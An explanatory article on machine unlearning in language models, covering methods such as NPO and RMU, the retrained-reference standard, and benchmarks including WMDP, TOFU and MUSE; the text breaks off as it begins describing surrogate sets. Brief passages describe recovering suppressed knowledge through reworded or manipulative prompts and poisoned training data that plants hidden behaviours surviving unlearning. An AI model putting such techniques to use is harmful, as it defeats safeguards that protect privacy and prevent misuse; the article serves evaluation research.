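# Measuring Retained Capability Rather Than Retained Text After Knowledge Removal

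## What it means to remove knowledge from a model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or the influence of chosen training data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces the idea to privacy rules and the need to remove individual training examples from deployed systems. Researchers later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where its results are difficult to measure. A developer can easily check whether a model still recites a deleted passage. It is harder to check whether the model can still use the information in the passage, and the two checks can give different results.

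### How a model comes to hold knowledge

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers. Training compares the model's prediction at each point in a large body of text with the token that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Researchers call the measure of error the loss, and the procedure for lowering it gradient descent.

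Nobody enters facts into the model during this process. If enough pages mention the year of an author's birth, the small shifts add up until that year is the most likely continuation of a sentence about it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, stress that weights store statistical relationships, not database entries, although for some copyrighted works these relationships are strong enough to reproduce the text almost word for word. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, cites Shi Zenglin of Hefei University of Technology, who explains that an app can delete a conversation in which someone mentioned a birthday, but a model already trained on that conversation keeps the link between person and date in its weights and may state the date in a new chat.

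Suppose a model is trained on a biography of an invented author who was born in 1950 and published a first novel in 1975. After an attempt to remove this knowledge, the model may still be able to recite a sentence from the biography. This is an example of retained text, which is wording the model can still reproduce or assigns a high probability. The model may also be able to work out that the author was about 25 when the novel came out, which the biography doesn't state. This ability is part of the model's retained capability, which is what it can still do with the knowledge, including answering questions it has never seen.

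People want some knowledge removed from models because of concerns about privacy, copyright and misuse. European law gives individuals a right to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that machine learning researchers commonly read this right as covering trained models too, though that reading is open to debate. In copyright, Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry about knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding wordings that get round the refusal. A model that lacked the knowledge could not reveal it, however the request was worded.

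### The main routes

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. The developer chooses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and adjusts the weights to raise the loss on it. But each step acts as strongly on text whose influence is already gone as on text that still influences the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that general ability soon dropped to zero under this method and the answers turned to gibberish.

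Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), has a brake built in. It minimises the average, over question-and-answer pairs $(x, y)$ in the forget set, of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the altered model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability under the original, and $\beta$ a setting the developer chooses. Once an answer has become far less likely than it used to be, the fraction is close to zero and the push dies away.

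Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The developer adjusts a few layers so that text from the forget set produces distorted activations, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the distortion as a controlled perturbation within a small window of layers.

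In data filtering, the developer leaves text about a domain out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* by screening documents for keywords associated with the domain and, in one version, then having a small classifier check some of the flagged documents.

### The retrained reference model

The usual standard of success is a model that never had the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML about what the word "unlearning" should mean, give the definition in its general form. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set, and $R$ the retain set, which is everything in $D$ except $F$. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training on $R$ can yield many slightly different models, some likelier than others. Write $\Theta_R$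 for such a model, $\Theta_D$ for one trained on everything, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the distribution over possible results. Unlearning is exact if, for every choice of $D$ and $F$,

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathrm{Unlearn}(\Theta_D, F)) = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R).$$

Large models rarely if ever meet that condition. Approximate unlearning asks only that some chosen distance between the two distributions be no more than a tolerance $\tau$. One popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's record may affect a published result. For every set of outcomes $S$, it requires

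$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, and it requires the same with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero, then no outcome, such as the model's naming a particular date, can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining, or the other way round.

The model trained the same way without the forget set is the retrained reference model. In practice researchers compare behaviour and not whole distributions. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, for example, take a set of $m$ test inputs and average the squared difference between the predictions of the unlearned model $\theta_u$ and the retrained one $\theta_r$:

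$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The test result then depends heavily on which inputs are used. Two models can give very similar answers to questions taken from the forget set but very different answers to questions that require the same knowledge in another form.

An unlearned model that refuses every question about the invented author's biography goes too far, and it fails this definition just as a model that remembers does. A model that never saw the biography would still give some answer about the year of birth, and it would occasionally guess right.

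It is also not always clear what belongs in $F$. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. A developer could widen the forget set to include such photographs, but it is hard to know where to stop. Keeping a model from working out formulas for toxic molecules might require removing high school chemistry.

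### Suppression and removal

A model may stop giving an answer because the knowledge has been removed from its weights, or because the knowledge has been suppressed, meaning it is still in the weights but the model no longer expresses it. A person typing questions sees the same thing in both cases.

Bogen and colleagues observe that most unlearning methods for generative AI target outputs and guarantee nothing about the weights. Yoon and colleagues sort the methods similarly, classing gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of likelihood because both lower the probability of particular outputs. They class RMU as obfuscation because it makes the model respond confusedly to certain inputs, which a model never trained on the material would not do.

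Shi's team asked a model treated with an existing unlearning method which city a certain person lived in, and it repeated a single word over and over. It gave the same word when they showed it a photograph and asked about hair colour, which requires no memory. Shi told 王 that a test measuring only how much private information a model reveals would give such a broken model a high score. Shi also warned that a fluent "I don't know" may be only a learned refusal.

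The practical way to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed is to try to recover it. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which paraphrases, questions in other languages or manipulative prompts recovered content that had seemed forgotten. In other studies they cite, a little further training recovered it, or even quantization, the routine rounding of weights to save memory. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study with the same pattern, in which models passed standard tests but seemed much less forgetful when given changed questions and strategic prompts. Recovering an answer with a reworded question shows that the knowledge was still there, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because there may be an effective method that nobody has tried.

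### Derived capability

The knowledge discussed so far has been facts such as dates, which a model either gives or does not. Yoon and colleagues argue that training data can also leave behind something broader, which they call a derived capability. This is a competence that plausibly comes from the forget set and carries over to cases outside it, such as a way of reasoning or a habit of style or tool use.

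In the main example, a developer takes step-by-step mathematics solutions written by another company's model and trains on them without permission. Several AI companies forbid this use of their models' outputs. The developer's model gets measurably better at mathematics, and the other company demands that the model unlearn the solutions. If the developer then shows that the model fails on every problem in the disputed collection, that is weak evidence of unlearning, because a model trained to refuse those problems or answer them with nonsense would also fail. The unauthorised data were valuable because they improved the model's reasoning in general, and that improvement would show up on problems outside the collection.

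Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of new problems but would have solved only 40% without the disputed data. After successful unlearning, it should solve about 40%. If it still solves 60%, the influence of the data remains, even if the model does badly on the original problems. If it solves 10%, the unlearning has also failed, because the developer has damaged the model. Only a reference model can provide the 40% figure, which is why Yoon and colleagues want tests of derived capability to be combined with tests against a reference.

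They accept the awkward implication that if part of the model's mathematical skill comes from the disputed data, real unlearning has to make it worse at mathematics. A method that blocks the original problems and keeps the skill may be a useful product, but by their definition the model has not unlearned the data.

Yoon and colleagues present the mathematics case as a thought experiment and report no measurements for it. Their empirical support comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to induce a hidden behaviour, such as misclassifying a chosen target. The purpose of the planted data is this derived capability, so it doesn't matter whether the model can recite the text. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), whose experiments they cite, used forget sets made up entirely of poisoned examples and found that existing unlearning methods often left the induced behaviour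 in place. This is good evidence that influence on behaviour can outlast an attempt at unlearning, but it does not show how often ordinary knowledge persists in the same way.

### Objections to the retraining standard

Many developers would say that a model only needs to stop disclosing the knowledge. They want to prevent users from extracting private details or dangerous instructions, and if no user can, what remains in the weights doesn't matter in practice. The law sometimes requires no more than this. In a 2019 case that Bogen and colleagues discuss, the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain results from European searchers but did not require it to erase the underlying data. Yoon and colleagues grant that non-disclosure is a legitimate goal and often a sufficient one, but they argue that a fixed set of questions shows only how the model responds to those questions. Different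 questions or further processing may still bring out the same information. The case for accepting non-disclosure is strongest when a model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can use filters to monitor traffic, and much weaker when anyone can download the weights and retrain the model.

A more practical objection is that building the reference model is impractical. Retraining a system with hundreds of billions of weights for one deletion request takes too much compute, and the original data or training set-up may no longer be available. Yoon and colleagues reply that the goal stays the same even when it is hard to check. As substitutes, they suggest repeating only the stage of training that introduced the forget set, running the comparison on a smaller model, or using the last version saved before the data entered. A developer who can do none of these should make a weaker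 claim, such as non-disclosure.

Yu and colleagues show that the order of a model's training stages affects what unlearning does later, a problem that more money would not solve. For a simplified linear model, they prove that if two copies learn the same data in opposite orders and then undergo the same gradient ascent, their predictions eventually diverge exponentially with the number of steps, so the copies cannot both match the same retrained model. Experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights also found an effect of training order: the loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems after unlearning differed by more than 20% between orders. Models that had learned the forget set last were generally the slowest to unlearn it. The result covers only methods that use the forget set alone and leaves open what methods that also train on retained data can do, but it means that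 success on one model is a poor guide to success on another with a different training history.

The third objection is that a retrained model may still be able to answer correctly, because other documents may contain the same fact or enough to infer it. The model may also make up an answer because it has lost the evidence it needed to be accurate. Yoon and colleagues think the standard should work this way. If the invented author's year of birth also appears in a newspaper article that stays in the training data, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to give it. Someone who wants the model never to give the year, whatever its source, is asking for a rule about outputs, and a developer should test it as one.

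### Which evidence for which aim

To support a claim of non-disclosure, the developer does not need a reference model, but does need to test the model persistently with reworded questions, other languages, and hostile prompts, and to state plainly what the testers tried.

To say that data has been deleted from a model is to say that the model now behaves as it would have without the forget set. Only a comparison with the retrained reference model, or an honest substitute, can support that claim. Yoon and colleagues would compare the models' output probabilities and use membership inference, which guesses whether a given text was in the training data. They would also test the models on new tasks that need the capability the data plausibly gave, and train them further to see whether the altered model recovers the lost knowledge where the reference does not. A low score for overlap with the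 deleted wording cannot support the claim, since the reference model itself may not score zero.

Legal disputes can depend on which of these claims a developer makes. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a Munich court held that the music generator Suno had reproduced songs by memorising them inside the model, and treated this as a separate infringement from the music it generated. On that view, a developer that blocks the outputs might still be liable. Lemley and Cooper expect that, under American law, a model will count as containing a copy only if someone can extract the work without much trouble, which would make suppression more likely to protect a developer.

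For preventing misuse, the goal is for the model to lose a capability, whichever documents it came from. A reference model retrained without the removed documents can be a misleading comparison, because it may piece together the same knowledge from the harmless documents that remain. Developers therefore have to test what the model can do on unfamiliar questions and tasks and, where outsiders can access the weights, what it can do after more training. Bogen and colleagues add that a user can put missing information into the prompt and have the model reason from it, so removing knowledge from the weights does not by itself make the whole system harmless.

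### WMDP

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity built by Li and colleagues. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions are proxies that cover knowledge close to hazardous knowledge or leading up to it, and the team removed anything its experts judged sensitive. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the released set.

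Alongside the test, they presented an unlearning method called CUT, now better known as RMU. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores in its virology and computer security sections fell sharply.

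Guessing on every question gives a score of about 25%. A score near 25% shows that the model, when asked in this format, picks the right letter about as often as a guesser. Li and colleagues offer two reasons to think a low score shows more than this. Accuracy on 122 especially sensitive biology questions that they had not published was similar to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning, so the drop was not confined to published questions. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a model's activations, and these recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance.

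A score near 25% on WMDP does not show that the knowledge has left the weights. The scoring software takes whichever letter from A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so a model with scrambled activations can get the same score as one that never learned any biology. The score does not show that data was deleted either, because WMDP has no retrained reference model, and Yoon and colleagues therefore class it as a test of capability suppression. Bogen and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions leave no room for open-ended reasoning, which someone with a real project would need from a model. This also limits what a high score shows. Li and colleagues caution that a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

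Small differences from 25% also need careful interpretation. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) uses a version of the test with 1,273 biology questions. Random guessing on that many questions scores between about 22.6% and 27.4% nineteen times out of twenty. Zephyr's 29.3% is a little above that range, so either some knowledge survived or the wording of some questions reveals the answer. A score far below 25% would also be suspicious, because a model can hardly avoid the right answers so consistently unless it can still distinguish them from the wrong ones.

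## Scores based on the removed text: TOFU and MUSE

A person or publisher who wants something removed from a model can usually point to a text, such as an article, a novel or a page of personal details. The simplest tests of unlearning check the model against that text. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they shaped the first benchmarks for unlearning in language models.

### Comparing a model with the original wording

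The most literal test is recitation, in which the tester gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares its continuation with the original. The model usually has to choose the most probable token at every step so that the result doesn't vary between runs. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* uses "verbatim memorization" to mean long exact matches with the training data. Its example is The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, which came with a 127-page exhibit of GPT-4 reproducing large parts of articles when given their opening sentences.

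An exact match is a strict requirement, since one changed word breaks it. ROUGE-L gives partial credit. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call the length of that sequence $L$. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{L}{\text{words in the original}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{L}{\text{words in the model's answer}},$$

and the F1 version combines them as $2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}/(\text{precision}+\text{recall})$.

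Suppose the invented author born in 1950 is named Mara Quintel, and the forget set contains the eight-word sentence "Mara Quintel was born in Lisbon in 1950." A tester asks where and when Quintel was born.

| Model's answer | Words matched in order | ROUGE-L recall | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Quintel was born in Lisbon in 1950. | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The novelist comes from Portugal's capital; her birth year is nineteen fifty. | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | Yes |
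| I don't know. | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | No answer |
| Mara Quintel was born in Madrid in 1962. | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | No |

The correct paraphrase and the refusal get the same score, although most paraphrases would share a word or two with the original and score slightly above zero. The last row is the worst result for anyone who wants to measure knowledge, because both facts are wrong but the score is high since the model has copied the sentence's structure.

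A tester can also skip the model's written answer and read off the probability it assigns to the original one. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain many tokens, so the usual score for an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is

$$P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an eight-token answer has a probability of about 0.43 and a twenty-token answer about 0.12, but both get a score of 0.9.

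Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) explain in *TOFU* why the probability of the right answer is worth measuring alongside ROUGE. A model may begin to write wrong answers while the probability of the right one stays unchanged, which they call an illusion of forgetting. The probability can also fall while the right answer remains the most likely one, so the model keeps giving it. Like ROUGE, this score depends on a particular wording. Training on one phrasing makes it more probable than other ways of stating the same fact, so unlearning can lower that phrasing's probability again without much effect on the model's knowledge of the fact.

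Membership inference instead uses likelihood to guess whether a text was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they trained on than on similar unseen text. If the loss on the forget set is still unusually low after unlearning, the data has left a trace. This test gives useful evidence about deletion but weak evidence about capability, because a model can have an ordinary loss on a biography and still correctly answer where the author was born.

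### "Who's Harry Potter?"

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2, an open 7-billion-weight model, forget the Harry Potter novels. They saw that raising the loss on the books would also make the model forget unrelated things. If a character says "My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mostly teaches it to forget how people introduce themselves. They wanted instead to replace each prediction specific to the books with one that a model unfamiliar with them might have made.

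To find those replacements, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned even more towards Harry Potter. Tokens whose scores rose in the copy were probably specific to the novels. With $v$ for a model's scores over all possible next tokens, they computed

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}}),$$

which pushes those tokens down and leaves the others alone. They also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with bland substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and recorded what the original model predicted on the substituted text. Finally they trained the model to make these generic predictions when it read the real books. This took about one hour on a graphics processor, against 184,000 hours for training Llama 2 in the first place.

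On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the Harry Potter books, a familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The altered model said that Harry Potter's two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". Scores on common benchmarks barely changed. For example, HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fell from 0.577 to 0.557.

It also still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich reported such leaks themselves, warned that their prompts might miss cleverer ways of extracting the knowledge, and released the model so that others could try. A few months later, *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reported that removing Harry Potter was harder than the experiment had suggested. Another weakness of the familiarity score was that nobody knew what a Llama 2 trained without the books would score. Eldan and Russinovich could not train one because they had no access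 to the model's training data.

### TOFU

Maini and colleagues avoided that problem by inventing the people to be forgotten. Their benchmark, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, all written by GPT-4. In an early batch, most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". The team then chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance to get more variety.

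A tester fine-tunes an existing model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because no other text mentions these authors, the tester can produce a retrained reference model with little compute by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the existing model on only the remaining authors' pairs.

The benchmark's main measurement is the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right answer and a set $A$ of five wrong answers in the same form. The truth ratio is

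$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

If a model gives a score of 0.60 to "Quintel's birthplace is Lisbon" and an average of 0.15 to the same sentence with Porto, Madrid and three other cities in place of Lisbon, the truth ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly rates the true answer above the false ones. If all six sentences score 0.20, the ratio is 1, and the model doesn't distinguish the true answer from the false ones. The truth ratio improves on ROUGE because a model trained to reply "I don't know" may still rate Lisbon well above Porto, and the ratio would show this.

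Forget quality then compares the unlearned model with the reference. The tester calculates the truth ratio for every forget-set question on both models, which gives two lists of numbers. For any value $x$, some share of each list lies at or below $x$, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap $D$ between those two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both lists came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference between the models, and a value below 0.05 conventionally means that it did.

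*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives a handy approximation for a forget set of $n$ questions:

$$\text{forget quality}\approx 2e^{-nD^2}.$$

A gap of 0.2 gives a forget quality of about 0.40, a comfortable pass, on the 40 questions about two authors, but about 0.0000002 on the 400 questions about twenty authors. A high forget quality on the smallest forget set is therefore fairly weak evidence that two models behave alike, because 40 questions are too few to reveal a moderate difference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also found that forget quality changed substantially depending on whether the tester scored the original answers or paraphrases of them.

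A second score, model utility, measures whether removal has damaged the model's other abilities. It combines nine measurements: probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio, each on the remaining fictional authors, on real authors and on general world facts. Maini and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if even one measurement is close to zero. Eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

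TOFU tested four simple methods, and none did well. When the target was only two fictional authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. Some methods reached high values on larger forget sets, but by then the models were unusable and often wrote gibberish. The methods also damaged knowledge outside the target. In one run, scores dropped sharply on the other fictional authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts.

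### MUSE

TOFU consists of questions and answers, so it has no long passages to recite. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead used real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. They took models that had not seen this text, trained them on it, and then applied eight unlearning methods. For comparison, they also trained models on the retain set only.

MUSE stands for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation. Three of its criteria reflect what the owner of the data would want: the model should not recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three reflect the needs of whoever runs the model. The model should keep its performance on other material, even when the forget set is larger or several removal requests arrive one after another.

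For the verbatim score, the model $f$ receives the first $l$ tokens of a passage $x$ and continues it. For the knowledge score, it answers a question $q$ whose recorded answer is $a$. ROUGE-L grades both, averaged over the forget set:

$$\text{verbatim}=\mathrm{mean}\,\big[\mathrm{ROUGE}(f(x_{[:l]}),\,x_{[l+1:]})\big],\qquad \text{knowledge}=\mathrm{mean}\,\big[\mathrm{ROUGE}(f(q),\,a)\big].$$

The knowledge score comes only slightly closer to measuring retained capability. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts of the text, so the answers are things the text states, sometimes in its own words. For a question about what Aunt Petunia tells her son, the recorded answer is her line about there being more in the frying pan.

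Even so, the two scores can come apart. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Verbatim score | Knowledge score | Knowledge score on retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| News, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News, NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
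| Books, before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, retrained reference | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Books, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, "Who's Harry Potter?" method | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

On the news articles, NPO combined with training on the retain set nearly eliminated recitation, but the model could still answer many questions about the articles, and its knowledge score was far above the reference's. The "Who's Harry Potter?" method had a similar effect on the books, cutting the verbatim score from 99.8 to 18.0 while the knowledge score fell by less than four points. Lee and colleagues used a simplified version that adjusts the model's predictions as it writes without changing its weights, so this is not a direct check on the 2023 result. The same method did not show this pattern on the news articles, where it lowered the knowledge score to 21.2, below the reference's.

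For the privacy criterion, Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record helped train a diagnostic model. Anyone who can tell that the record was in the data can connect the patient with the disease. They ran a membership inference test to separate the forget set from similar unseen text and summarised its success as an area under the curve (AUC). In their set-up an AUC of about 0.5 means that the test can't tell the two apart, a value near 0 means that the forget set looks too familiar, and a value near 1 means that it looks too strange. The leakage score compares this with the retrained reference:

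$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The news model scored −99.8% before unlearning and +105.8% after NPO with training on the retain set, about as far from zero on the other side. The method had made the articles so improbable that an observer could identify them by their low probability. Most of the other methods also missed zero in one direction or the other. Performance on retained material declined further when the team enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and again when they ran four removals in sequence.

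### Why zero is the wrong target

Gradient ascent has the lowest scores in the table because the model has stopped functioning. It scores zero on everything, including the material it was supposed to keep. Lower scores are usually read as better, but even a model that never saw the articles scores 20.8 and 33.1, because it can continue a news story with plausible phrases and repeat names from the question.

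TOFU shows the same thing. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports that a Llama 2 model trained without the forgotten authors had a ROUGE-L score of 0.40 on questions about them and gave the recorded answers a normalised probability of 0.15. The model trained on everything scored 0.99 on both. Maini and colleagues measured a ROUGE-L score of 0.36 for Llama 2 before it had seen any of the 200 authors. Much of this overlap presumably comes from sentences like the wrong answer about Madrid, which repeat the name and the form of the question. An unlearned model should therefore have a ROUGE-L score of about 0.40, and a score of 0.05 is as far off as 0.75.

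Forget quality, which compares distributions of truth ratios, is a better measure, but it doesn't reliably detect a broken model either. In the same 2024 results, one variant of gradient ascent reduced ROUGE-L, probability and model utility to 0.00 on the two-author task. Its forget quality was 0.016, which is still a fail but more than a hundred times higher than the score for plain gradient ascent, which had left the model working. Forget quality can therefore be interpreted only alongside model utility.

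The 2023 experiment and both benchmarks are early work in the field, but researchers still use them. "Who's Harry Potter?" now serves mainly as a baseline. Yoon and colleagues class it as knowledge editing because it replaces the model's answers with substitutes. TOFU remains a routine test for new methods. *TULIP* (September 2026) reports forget quality on TOFU and on a set of invented sales contracts. Calculations vary slightly between papers. *Replay What Matters* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities where the original formula takes the ordinary average, so one relatively likely wrong answer counts for less.

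More seriously, some researchers have dropped the reference model. Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that run TOFU without it and count a failure to reproduce the recorded answer as forgetting. They make a related complaint about MUSE, which trains a reference model and uses it properly to measure privacy leakage but treats lower verbatim and knowledge scores as better. Under both practices, a model can improve its score by refusing to answer.

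Good agreement with the reference on the standard questions may not be enough either. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found forget quality of 0.919 to 0.999 for three methods on TOFU. When they changed the questions, the four methods that fine-tune the model leaked the forgotten information in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses, compared with 87.5% with no unlearning. An AI judge decided what counted as a leak and sometimes accepted wrong answers, so the gap between the two kinds of test is more convincing than the exact percentages.

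### Cutting recitation while keeping reasoning

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Goodfire looked for the parts of a model's weights that recitation depends on and deleted them, rather than training the model to forget particular passages.

They used curvature as a guide, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights are nudged in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, a small nudge in some direction raises the loss sharply, because reciting the passage depends on a precise setting. But each passage has its own sensitive direction, so these directions look almost flat when averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts rely on stay curved. Low average curvature is therefore a sign of weights that serve only a few texts.

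To estimate it for a weight matrix $W$, the team ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded how the matrix's inputs varied together and how the gradients at its output did. This gives two sets of directions, $v_j$ for the inputs and $u_i$ for the outputs, with sizes $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. The matrix can then be written as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j,$$

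where the product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ estimates the curvature of each piece. They sorted the pieces, kept the most curved ones until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and used known memorised passages only to choose the layers and settings.

Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a collection of memorised training passages exactly. The curvature method reduced this to 3.4%, and reduced exact recitation of a separate set of famous historical quotations from 99.9% to 16.1%. Balanced Subnet, an unlearning method that, unlike the curvature method, trains on a forget set, reduced exact recitation to 6.0% for the training passages but only to 60.0% for the quotations. Both methods also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity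 from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature method and to 23.6 with Balanced Subnet.

Merullo and colleagues then measured how much of its original performance the edited model kept on other tasks. It kept 95% to 106% on logical reasoning, where it sometimes improved, 93% to 99% on questions where the prompt contained the relevant text, 74% to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

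The model still had roughly four fifths of its factual recall and nearly all its logical reasoning, but a test of recitation alone would have suggested that almost everything was gone. However, the factual questions were general trivia, not questions about the passages that the model had stopped reciting. The experiment therefore shows that a model can lose most of its ability to recite text while keeping most of its general capability, but it does not show how much the model still knew from any one deleted passage.

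The loss of accuracy seems to depend a good deal on how common a fact is. Accuracy on well-covered facts, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company chief executives, the rarest kind of fact in the set, fell by 78%. If that holds more widely, an edit that stops recitation may also remove much of a model's knowledge about a private person who appears on a single web page, but very little of its knowledge about a famous novel.

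## Forgetting a novel but not its fan fiction: the Erasure Illusion study

A model can learn about a famous novel from the novel itself, but also from reviews, wiki pages and fan fiction, which is new stories by readers using the book's characters and setting. Someone who asks a developer to remove a novel might expect the model to get worse at fan fiction about it too. Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Erasure Illusion* that a novel could count as unlearned by a standard score even when the same score showed no notable unlearning on its fan fiction.

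The Erasure Illusion study fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction about them. It then used NPO to unlearn one novel, called Book X, with the other 11 as the retain set. Book X came out after Llama's original training cutoff, so the model had not been trained on it before the fine-tuning. The study avoided the more usual Harry Potter books because so many English datasets contain text about them.

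The Erasure Illusion study scored each fan fiction sentence with Min-K% Prob, a form of membership inference that uses only a sentence's least probable tokens. If a model trained on a sentence, even its most surprising words should be fairly probable, so a high score suggests that the model still remembers it. The study also measured how far each sentence lay from its 100 nearest neighbours in the novel, Book X, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. It computed these by averaging the activations in the model's last layer. The further a fan fiction sentence lay from those neighbours, the less unlearned it appeared.

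Jia and colleagues take this as a fault in the score, since fan fiction builds on the novel however far apart their embeddings are. A simpler explanation is that the model had trained directly on the fan fiction, which was in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Min-K% Prob is meant to detect training text, so a high score was correct for fan fiction that nobody had tried to remove. The experiment shows that unlearning a novel can leave related text largely untouched, but not that what remained came from the novel.

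### Writing a surrogate set

Few forget sets have fan fiction based on them, so Jia and colleagues devised a procedure that generates a substitute, called a surrogate set. The surrogate set contains sentences that a model can partly learn from the forget set but that do not appear in it. The procedure requires only the forget set and the model before unlearning.

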